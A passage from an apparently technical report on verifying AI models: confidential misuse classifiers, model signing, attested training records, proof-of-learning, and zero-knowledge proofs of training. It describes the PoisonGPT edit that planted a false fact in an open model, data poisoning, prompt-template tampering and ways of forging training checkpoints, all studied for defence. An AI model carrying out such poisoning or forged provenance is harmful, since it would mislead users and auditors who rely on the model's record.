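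CORDE's investigating agent could instead read the letter inside the TEE and send the provider a short explanation, which the hospital could also see. But the provider would then be relying on one model to correct another's mistake.

### Changes to the classifier

A provider could change what the classifier looks for without changing its fixed list of messages. Under pressure from a government, for example, it could replace a classifier for cyberattacks with one that identifies patients who have had a particular treatment, and keep the old category names. Attestation would expose the replacement if the measured software contained the classifier's hash. The announcements of Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards don't mention attestation, so customers may have to rely on the companies to tell them about changes.

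Legitimate changes to classifiers are also a problem. Providers have to update them as new kinds of misuse appear, and a hospital that took a month to review each version would spend that month using an outdated one or none. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved difficulties of such designs.

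### Court orders

A court can order a provider to hand over only what the provider has or can get. Under Anthropic's default, that includes at least 30 days of conversations. If the customer holds the text and the keys, the provider has only alerts, and the court has to turn to the customer for the text. A customer such as a hospital would then be holding records that it might not otherwise have kept. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. OpenAI's Private Retention makes an exception where the law requires human review, which suggests that OpenAI has some way to make that text readable.

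A court could also order a provider to start collecting text. With an attested service, the provider would have to install different software, and the hospital's check would fail. In CORDE, the altered software couldn't decrypt earlier conversations, because the ledger releases their key only to the approved version. The provider could still use the approved software to declare the conversations and hand them over, but the hospital would see the record. An order requiring secrecy would therefore conflict with the design.

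### Misuse spread over many accounts

Customer-held storage is weakest against campaigns that involve many customers. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic pointed to an operation against about 50 organisations, in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents. A provider that holds all the text can compare accounts. If each customer's text is stored separately under its own key, a scan of one store shows only that customer's part of the campaign. This limitation is now the best argument for Anthropic's original policy. In its August post, OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a risk but doesn't explain how its system would compare different customers' data.

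The provider could compare the alerts it receives from different customers, although this helps only if the separate parts are suspicious enough to raise alerts. Alternatively, an attested program could read many customers' conversations together and release only a warning. The customers would have to trust one program with their combined data, and a single flaw could expose all of it. CORDE rejects any computation that mixes two users' data, so it can't currently support such a program.

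### Who decides what counts as misuse

In all these systems, the provider mostly decides what counts as misuse. It writes the usage policy, trains the classifier and sets the threshold for an alert. The law defines a few categories, such as child sexual abuse material. Customers who review flagged conversations can dispute an alert, but they can't change the category that triggered it.

Attestation can show that the classifier is the same one as last month, and could help prove that it ran on a particular answer, but it cannot show what the classifier flags. Publishing the policy and the error rates would help outsiders judge it. Publishing the classifier itself could also help misusers evade it, so the best arrangement is probably a private audit, as with unpublished serving software. The hospital would then depend on the auditor to notice if the classifier treated a letter about a patient's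 morphine dose as a request to make drugs.

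## Proving how a model was made with attested training

An auditor who examines a misuse classifier, or the model that writes the hospital's letters, usually starts from the finished weights. Tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, so the auditor would also like to know how the developer made the weights. A developer can make three separate claims about this:

1. A particular organisation published these weights.
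2. The weights came from a stated training program, dataset and starting model.
3. Nothing else went into them.

A digital signature is evidence only for claim 1. Claims 2 and 3 need evidence about the training run. In attested training, hardware signs a record of the run. This record can support claim 2 fairly well, but it can support claim 3 only under further conditions.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Mithril Security, the startup that later built AICert, showed how little users could check about a model they had downloaded. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used an algorithm called ROME, which edits a model's weights directly, without retraining. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. It answered most other questions as before, and its accuracy on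 ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

ToxiGen doesn't cover the moon, so that figure is little evidence of how well the edit was hidden. But a tester who doesn't know which fact has changed is unlikely to ask about it.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin announced that the model was malicious. Users could have detected the false name by requiring EleutherAI's signature. But a signature check would not have exposed the edit if someone inside EleutherAI had made it before the release, because the altered file would have had a genuine signature.

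### Model signing

Signing a model has become easier since then. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released in June 2025. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the release, including the weights and configuration files, and signs the list. It can sign with its own long-lived key or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service, to get a short-lived certificate for an identity such as an email address.

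Adoption of model signing is uneven. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models, that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity and records the signature in a public log. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat offers the signing tool as a technology preview, according to its *Model Transparency*.

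A publisher can also sign statements about a model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, about the process that produced it, and about properties such as a test score. In its scheme, each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A signed list of training data is therefore still only the developer's claim. The signature makes the claim somewhat more credible, because the developer can't deny having made it if it is found to be false, but the signature doesn't help anyone check whether the claim is true.

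Signatures often cover less than users assume. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers commonly sign only some of the files, such as the weights. An attacker can then alter the unsigned templates that wrap a user's prompt in standard text. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this.

Conversion is a harder problem. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy, usually made by someone other than the developer, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies and found none that recorded everything needed to reproduce its file. For four of the repositories, they supplied two details the publishers had left out and reproduced seven of eight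 files exactly. Better record-keeping would apparently solve much of the problem.

### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. A customer can sometimes check the list by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used operating system, pass such a test. An AI bill of materials lists the data, code and procedure behind a model and ties the list to the hash of the weights. The US Army asked companies for information about AI bills of materials in November 2023.

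Retraining a model usually produces different weights, so retraining can't confirm how the original was made. A trusted person or system therefore has to record the training as it happens.

### How AICert records a training run

AICert records fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It relies on a TPM, whose registers software can extend but not overwrite. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the company's other documentation describe these steps:

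1. AICert starts a virtual machine, and registers 0 to 13 record the firmware, boot loader and operating system as they load.
2. AICert hashes the certificate of the server that will manage the training and adds the hash to register 15.
3. It hashes the inputs, meaning the training settings and data, and adds the result to register 14.
4. It packages the inputs in a container and runs Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program.
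5. It hashes the finished weights and adds that hash to the record in the last two registers.
6. The TPM signs the register values with its attestation key.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model fine-tunes an open model on 20,000 discharge letters about invented patients. A simplified record, with made-up and shortened hashes, might look like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Machine and AICert software | 5c1e… |
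| Base model | b704… |
| Training settings | 19af… |
| Dataset (20,000 letters) | e3d2… |
| Finished weights | 7a90… |
| Signature | TPM's attestation key, over the registers |

An auditor who has the dataset can hash it and compare the result with e3d2…. The auditor can also recalculate the register values from the listed hashes and check them against the signed ones. If the auditor's March report gives 7a90… as the hash of the tested model, the record describes the training of that model. Later editing the weights with ROME would change the hash, so the edited file would no longer match the record.

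The TPM only signs numbers that software gives it, so a program could hash one dataset and train on another without the TPM detecting it. The auditor therefore also has to examine AICert's code and check that the first entry matches it. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* acknowledges this and warns against using AICert in production.

Aguirre and Millet list further limits. The prototype covers fine-tuning but not training from scratch, runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and accepts only data publicly available online. As of July 2024, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested its robustness. It also doesn't detect poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to make the model misbehave. The TPM is virtual, so anyone who relies on the record has to trust Microsoft's cloud as well as Mithril Security's code.

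### Attesting a property of private data

The dataset's hash is most useful to someone who can inspect the dataset. If the developer had used real patients' letters, it couldn't publish them, and an outsider couldn't tell from the hash what the data contained. Property attestation addresses this by having trusted hardware compute a stated property of the data or model and sign the result.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built such a system with Intel's SGX enclaves. A short program called a measurer runs in the enclave. For a dataset D, it computes a property P, such as the share of records about women, and the enclave signs

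(P, h(D)),

where h is a hash function. For a training run, the enclave signs the hashes of the dataset, the model's design, the training settings and the finished weights. Both statements contain h(D), so a verifier can combine them. The hospital could learn that its model came from a dataset in which 51% of the letters concern women, without seeing a letter. Laminator can also attest a model's accuracy on a given test set.

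Laminator offers some support for claim 3. By default, the program in the enclave can open only files on a list. The enclave's measurement includes the hashes of files marked "trusted", so the operator can't replace them. But the list may also contain "allowed" files, which the enclave doesn't check, so a verifier has to make sure that no training data could have come from them.

Laminator's measurements added at most 0.32% to training time and 2.05% to the time for computing a property of a dataset, compared with doing the same work in a CPU enclave without them. Training in a CPU enclave is already slow. A text classifier with only 2 million parameters took about two and a half days to train, and the largest model had 14.7 million. Laminator's security also depends on nobody having extracted the enclave's signing key.

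Attesting that a program ran doesn't show that the program is correct. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one person. An attestation could show that the developer used the method, but not that its implementation was free of bugs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to attest differentially private training on older GPUs that lack a confidential mode. The GPU does the heavy calculations, and a CPU enclave repeats a random sample of them to check the results. The enclave also adds the noise and updates the model.

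### Large datasets and GPUs

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026), which shares three authors with Laminator, extended property attestation to language models. The system ran in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX, connected to an Nvidia H100. It can attest dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantisation and evaluation. Each signed report covers the hashes of the inputs and outputs, and includes the GPU's own attestation if the work used a GPU. Attesting quantisation would link a quantised copy to the signed original, the link Liu and Tsai found missing.

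Large datasets cause a problem that didn't arise in Laminator's tests. The Pile, a collection of training text, takes up more than 800 GB and doesn't fit in protected memory. The program has to leave such a dataset on an ordinary disk and read records as it needs them, usually in random order. The operator controls the disk and could supply one version of a record when the program hashes the dataset and another during training.

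PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it for training. An ordinary running hash would depend on the random order, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together instead. If the program reads each of n records once, the result is

MSH(D) = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q,

where dᵢ‖i is record i followed by its position and q is a large prime. Suppose three records have the hashes 12, 35 and 71, and q is 997. The result is 907 in any order. If the operator alters the second record so that its hash becomes 36, the result is 762. Including the position exposes an operator who swaps records on the disk. PAL\*M can also attest that this product and an ordinary hash belong to the same dataset, in case the auditor has only the ordinary one.

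The table shows how much longer each task took with PAL\*M's measurements than without them, calculated from the published times.

| Task | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a statistic of BookCorpus, a collection of novels | 0.02% | 74% |
| Preparing 1% of BookCorpus for training | 0.4% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.2% | 1.4% |
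| Testing Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 2.6% | 12.6% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the task. That adds little to fine-tuning, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but a lot to computing a simple statistic, which takes under 4 milliseconds. The paper reports the slowdown for the statistic as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the total time including hashing. All the figures exclude the overhead of confidential mode.

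The speed is acceptable, at least for training, but the scale is small. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and developers now train large models on many machines at once. Each machine could attest its own share of the data, and multiplying the results would give the value for the whole dataset. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work, partly because some of the machines might be corrupt.

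They used the program Tamarin to verify that their protocol resists an operator who controls the host and the network. The proof assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as intended, and the threat model excludes physical attacks. That exclusion is a bigger problem for training than for the hospital's letters, because the developer under scrutiny may own the machines and could extract a signing key from one, as in the TEE.fail attack. Accepting records only from another company's guarded data centre would be safer.

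### Records across a whole pipeline

A finished model usually passes through several stages, often at different companies. One might clean the data, another train the model and a third adapt it for hospitals. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose linking their records. At each stage, software hashes everything that goes in and comes out, and signs a record with a key generated in a TEE. The record for stage n is, in outline,

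aₙ = Sign(inputs, operation, outputs, H(aₙ₋₁)),

so it contains a hash of the record before it. Nobody can replace an early record without breaking the link to all the later ones. Atlas publishes the records in a transparency log, and a verifier can follow the chain back as far as its policy requires. If the company in the middle skipped a required filtering step, the missing record would reveal it.

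The Atlas prototype runs on Intel TDX. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% to training time in two case studies that fine-tuned existing models. Atlas assumes that the hardware is sound and that whoever runs the log is honest. It also doesn't attest GPUs, so a verifier has no hardware evidence about the processors that do most of the work in training a large model. Chantasantitam and colleagues add that Atlas hashes whole files, which gives an operator time to change a dataset after it is hashed but before it is used.

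### Hard cases for an accurate record

Suppose the hospital's model comes with a complete AICert record and every hash matches, but 200 of the 20,000 training letters leave out a patient's penicillin allergy, all of them written from notes that mention a certain clinic. The model may learn to do the same, and the record would still be accurate. Aguirre and Millet correctly list the detection of poisoned data as unsolved, so they are wrong to write that a verifier can use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. With the record, an auditor can be sure of searching the dataset the model was trained on. If the auditor finds the 200 letters, everyone whose model has the dataset's hash, e3d2…, in its record will know that their model was trained on them too.

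No AICert record shows how the base model was made. If the developer had fine-tuned PoisonGPT on clean letters, the record would list PoisonGPT's hash as the base model, and the fine-tuned model could still give the false answer about the moon. Only a reader who already knew that hash would be alerted. Atlas could extend the chain further back if earlier records existed, but for large models they generally don't. In the published tests of these four systems, the largest model trained from scratch was GPT-2.

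A developer could also train many models and certify only one. The other models don't matter to the hospital as long as it can verify that the certified one writes its letters. They matter more if the certificate includes a test score. If a mediocre model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer could then publish a truthful record of a model that passed by luck. A regulator that wants to know how much computing power a developer has used faces a similar problem, because the record of one run gives no information about machines that produced no records. Requiring developers to register each run in advance would help only if they couldn't train in secret.

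Claims that certain data were absent from training are the hardest to prove. Millet writes in *AICert v1.0* that AICert lets providers prove that a model "wasn't trained on copyrighted, biased, or non-consensual personal data", but a hash alone can't show this. Suppose a publisher wants proof that its medical textbook is not in the training data. The record gives a single hash for the entire dataset, so the textbook's own hash wouldn't appear there even if the dataset contained the whole text.

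Someone has to search the data, and if the data are private, a measurer like Laminator's could do this inside a TEE and sign the number of matching passages. The publisher could check that number without seeing anything else. The publisher would also need evidence that the training program could read no other files, and a similar search of the base model's training data. Even then, a search for exact matches could return zero even if the data contained a translation or a close paraphrase. And if the developer had another model write some of the training letters, the search wouldn't reveal whether that model had learned from the textbook.

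## Verifying training by repeating it or by mathematical proof

An attested training record is trustworthy only if the chip's signing key stays secret. An auditor could avoid relying on the key by repeating the training, if honest runs of the same code produced the same weights.

### Why two runs of the same code differ

Training programs use random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. This randomness is easy to repeat, because the program generates all of it from one number, the seed, which the developer can record. The remaining differences between runs come mostly from rounding.

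Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

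*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows, using actual number formats, that the order of addition can change the result. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625, but swapping the last two numbers gives 23.375.

A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. GPUs with different numbers of processing units split it differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can change the order in which threads finish. Software settings can force repeatable results on one type of GPU. But Srivastava and colleagues found that three types of Nvidia GPU still produced different weights with the same seed, software version and settings. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that the hardware and software details that cause such differences are often not fully known.

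Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so small differences grow. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured this growth on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using a scale on which two independently trained models are a distance of 1 apart. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, but repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave about 0.96, almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. Forcing repeatable operations reduced the error to 0.57 but made the model less accurate.

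### Saved checkpoints and how researchers forged them

Jia and colleagues concluded that a verifier should repeat short stretches of training instead of the whole run. Their method, proof-of-learning, was meant to let a model's owner show that it had done the training, so that someone who stole the weights couldn't claim the model as their own.

The owner saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every k steps. It also records the settings and which data it used in each step. The verifier loads the checkpoint from step t, Wₜ, repeats the next k steps and compares its own result, W′ₜ₊ₖ, with the owner's next checkpoint. It accepts the stretch if

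distance(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ,

where the threshold δ allows for rounding differences. To save computing time, the verifier repeats only the few stretches in each pass through the data that changed the weights most. Jia and colleagues expected a forger to need at least one suspiciously large jump. They also argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

In August 2021, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* contradicted the second claim by describing how to invent checkpoints and then alter the training data until the checkpoints passed. The inventors of proof-of-learning and a new colleague examined this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that it worked only with loose settings, which a verifier could tighten. They also published two attacks of their own that needed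 less computation and that tighter settings did not stop.

Suppose the stolen weights are a distance of 100 from a random starting point, and δ is 1. In the first attack, the forger places checkpoints 0.5 apart on a straight line from the starting point to the stolen weights. The forger also records a learning rate of almost zero, which means each training step hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a stretch, the weights end up about 0.5 from the next checkpoint, which is within δ, so they pass. The forgery passes even if the verifier checks every stretch, although the forger has done no training.

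The second attack exploits the rule for choosing which stretches to check. If the verifier checks the five largest in each pass, the forger genuinely trains five stretches with a high learning rate, to make them the largest, and invents the rest.

Both attacks exploit the shortcuts that made proof-of-learning practical. The verifier has to tolerate some error, but nobody knows how much error honest training should produce at each step, so a fixed threshold leaves room for false steps. The test also reduces millions of weights to a single distance, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can pass such a test. Checking only a sample of the training run is also of little use if the forger can influence which stretches are sampled.

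Fang and colleagues stopped all the known attacks by making the threshold proportional to the size of each update. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, and traced the difficulty to unsolved problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

### Testing a claim about training data

The hospital worries less about thieves than about a developer that misstates its training data. Such a developer already has the finished weights, so it could use similar tricks to fabricate a record of training them on harmless letters. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed tests for this case in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier looks for inconsistencies among them.

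One defence takes the seed out of the developer's control. The developer must calculate it from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₙ) || r),

where H is a hash function, the d's are the training examples and r is a short number that allows several experiments on the same data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one letter, the order changes completely. It therefore can't design a letter to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches that letter.

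Another test uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just read. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fade. An invented checkpoint doesn't show the jump. If the verifier tests 1% of the data, the new checks cost about 1.3% of the computation used for training. It can then repeat any stretch that looks suspicious.

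The tests worked on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the memorisation effect also appeared in models of up to 1 billion. Checkpoints that lay on a straight line failed the memorisation test. The verifier could tell when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a stretch of training. Secretly added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of text it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one stretch, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the stretch confirmed the addition.

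The tests can miss smaller additions, and would probably miss 200 letters that omit penicillin allergies if the developer secretly trained on them. Choi and colleagues also say that their method can't detect small edits to the weights, so it might well miss a change like the one in PoisonGPT. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training and nobody can specify that data in advance.

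In *SciCheck* (November 2026), candidates post a blueprint of their data, model design and settings before they train, which makes it harder to invent a training history that matches the weights afterwards. The verifier then repeats short stretches of the training and, for the run as a whole, checks only whether the snapshots look like those of a genuine run. The verifier still has to allow for rounding when repeating a stretch.

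### Two runs and a referee

Srivastava and colleagues tried to eliminate the rounding differences. If two honest runs produce exactly the same weights, the verifier needs no threshold, so a forger has no margin to exploit.

In one scheme, a client pays a trainer to train a model and, if it becomes suspicious, asks an auditor to repeat the whole run. The trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes into a tree with a single root, as in a transparency log. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, one of the two has made a mistake or is lying, and a judge who lacks the resources to repeat the training has to decide which party is wrong.

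Suppose the run has a million steps, and both parties hash the weights after each one. They first compare hashes at step 500,000. If these match, they compare at step 750,000. If those differ, they go back to step 625,000, and so on. Each round halves the range, so after about 20 rounds they reach a single step where they agree on the weights before it but not after it. The judge repeats that step to see who is right. A trainer that refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit fails the audit.

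To get identical weights, both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs begin in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. With whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

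However, the auditor must not copy every rounding decision. If the trainer got 2.0001 and rounded down to 2, an auditor who got 1.9999 and also rounded down would get 1. The trainer therefore doesn't record its decisions for values this close to a rounded number.

The method produced identical weights on all three types of GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million parameters trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to log them all. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 MB per step, so a million steps would need about 20 terabytes. A dishonest trainer could also tamper with the log to choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models, where n is the number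 of borderline values, although all of them would come from the agreed data and settings.

Newer systems fix the order of the calculations, so they don't need a log. *Verde* (2025) uses a software library called RepOps, whose operations give the same bits on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (September 2026) applies RepOps to the complete training of a model with about a billion parameters. The number of GPUs in a cluster normally affects the order in which a model sees its training text, so *OPEN-1B* also arranges the text in one numbered sequence of windows. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a given window, but not the window's place in the sequence. An auditor with a smaller cluster can therefore repeat the run exactly, though it will take longer.

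*TAO* (2025) tolerates rounding differences within calculated limits and uses a similar search to settle disputes. Its tests cover only a model's forward pass (the calculation that turns an input into an output), not training.

All these schemes need at least one honest party to repeat the work, because the judge acts only when two results differ. If the only auditor colludes with the trainer or makes the same mistake, the roots match and the judge never checks the run. One honest auditor is enough to expose a false run, however many dishonest ones approve it, because it can lead the judge to the faulty step. *Verde* therefore calls for many independent trainers that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as trainers renting from the same data centre might. Someone also has to pay them for the training and for answering the judge.

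Choi and colleagues note that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined. Rare audits could still deter cheating, but the auditor also needs the training data and the starting weights. A developer that trained on real patients' letters could use only an auditor with permission to read them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

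A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For training, the developer publishes the hashes of its dataset D, starting weights W₀ and finished weights W. It then proves the statement

"I know D, W₀ and W with these hashes, and W = Train(D, W₀)",

where Train is the agreed procedure with its settings. The hospital could check the proof without seeing a single letter. It wouldn't need to trust a chip maker or an auditor, only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof. Checking is typically much cheaper than repeating the calculation, according to Allen and colleagues.

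Producing the proof is the slow part. The developer has to translate the training into equations between whole numbers, and every multiplication adds more equations. In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published Kaizen, a system that produces these proofs for neural networks. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step, and that their own method took 6 seconds. At Kaizen's speed, proving a million steps would take about 42 years.

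Proofs of fine-tuning now work on much larger models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It proves one training step on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. If the hospital's developer fine-tuned such a model on 20,000 letters, 16 at a time, it would need 1,250 steps, and the proofs would take about 87 hours. That is slow but practical for a model that may stay in use for a year.

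However, VeriLoRA proves single training steps, not a full run. Like Kaizen, it also uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of decimal places, so the proof doesn't cover the floating-point calculation a GPU normally performs.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Their proposal of June 2026 would add only 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the saving comes from proving small random samples of the run:

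1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The auditor's own devices, attached to the network, hash the messages between machines. Without these devices, the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
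3. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its results at random. The developer repeats that part from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that the entries are correct, including the GPU's rounding.

If an error affects 1% of the entries in a table of results, checking 4,605 of them will miss it with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰. Extra training data would also show up. If the developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs detect this with probability

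1 − α^(−Q).

Two checks catch a tenfold excess of data 99% of the time, while catching 1% of extra data with the same confidence takes about 460 checks. This would improve on the 2023 tests. Each proof could also include a running total of the computing power used, so that a regulator could enforce a limit on it, at least for runs that the auditor's devices observe.

The figure of 2% to 10% is mostly the overhead of making GPUs produce identical results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s, and assumed that it would be similar for a model almost 60 times as large. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so the auditor would ask mostly for proofs of small parts. In their example, they estimated that all the proofs for a $100 million training run would cost about $326,000.

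They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has proved backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Large runs often split each layer across the GPUs in a server, and the existing settings that make this repeatable slow the connections by 64% to 89%, a loss the overhead estimate leaves out.

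The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the most advanced models use at least one of these, so the title's claim that this is "possible" is still a prediction.

For now, the practical options for a developer that wants to keep its data secret are attested training and, for small jobs, a zero-knowledge proof. If the developer can show the data to an auditor, repeating the training run exactly provides stronger evidence than either set of checkpoint tests.

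| Method | Who or what must be trusted | Extra computing | Largest model shown | Do the data stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested training (PAL\*M) | Chip makers, the measured code and whoever guards the machines | Up to about 6% for training, plus the cost of confidential mode | 8 billion parameters (fine-tuning) | Yes |
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | The verifier, and a test that forgers have beaten | Repeating a sample of steps | ResNet-50, about 23 million | Not from the verifier |
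| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | The verifier, and tests without a security proof | About 1.3%, plus repeating suspicious stretches | 1 billion | Not from the verifier |
| Refereed training with a rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | At least one honest auditor, and the judge | 20–40% for the trainer, plus a full second run | 117 million (fine-tuning) | Not from the auditor |
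| Exact repetition with RepOps (*Verde*, *OPEN-1B*) | At least one honest party that repeats the run | A full second run, plus the cost of fixed-order arithmetic | About 1 billion | Not from whoever repeats the run |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | The cryptography and the checking software | 22 minutes per step | 10 million | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (VeriLoRA) | The same | About 250 seconds per step | 13 billion (single steps) | Yes |
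| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | The cryptography, the checking software and the auditor's network devices | 2–10%, estimated | None yet | Yes |

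## Proving which model and safeguards produced an answer

A proof of training ends with the hash of the finished weights. It gives the hospital no evidence about which weights wrote this morning's discharge letters. To connect the model's history to its letters, the hospital needs three documents that name the same hash:

1. A training certificate, such as an AICert record, states which code and data produced the weights with the hash 7a90….
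2. The auditor's March report gives test results for the weights with the hash 7a90….
3. An attestation report from the cloud company's server shows that its software loads only weights with the hash 7a90….

If the hashes match, the certificate and the March test results both apply to the weights on the server that the hospital is using.

### From the certificate to the letter

The third document takes the most engineering, because the server loads its weights after the chip has taken the launch measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, describes a tool for this called Modelwrap. It packages the weights as a read-only disk volume and combines the hashes of the volume's blocks into one root hash. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, a configuration file lists the root hash, and the kernel's start-up settings contain a hash of that file. The launch measurement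 covers those settings, so it would change if the root hash did. The kernel also checks the weights against the root hash every time it reads them, which stops the operator from swapping the weights later.

The root hash is computed from a disk volume, so it differs from the hash the auditor computed from the weights file (7a90…). Somebody has to show that both hashes belong to the same weights. The simplest solution is for the auditor to package the file it tested into the volume and print both hashes in its report.

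Without the training certificate, the hospital would still know that an auditor had tested the model that writes its letters. But if the letters omitted some patients' allergies, the auditor would not know which training dataset to search for the cause.

Without the audit, the hospital would have a well-documented model that only its developer had tested. Without the serving attestation, the cloud company could run a cheaper model even if the certificate and the audit were both accurate. Anyone with a stolen signing key could also forge the third document.

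Attestation identifies the server while the hospital is connected to it, but the letter saved in the patient's file contains no proof of which server produced it. If the patient sues a year later, the hospital will want the server's signature on that letter. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who built PAL\*M to attest training, also define a signed record for a single answer. It contains hashes of the prompt, the model, the answer and the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). For a conversation, the record also includes a hash of the earlier messages, since they affect the answer too.

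Bicakci's design for grant applications records two hashes of the input, one of the original file and one of the cleaned-up text that the model received. The hospital would want both, because software that shortens long notes could cut the mention of the allergy before the model saw it.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

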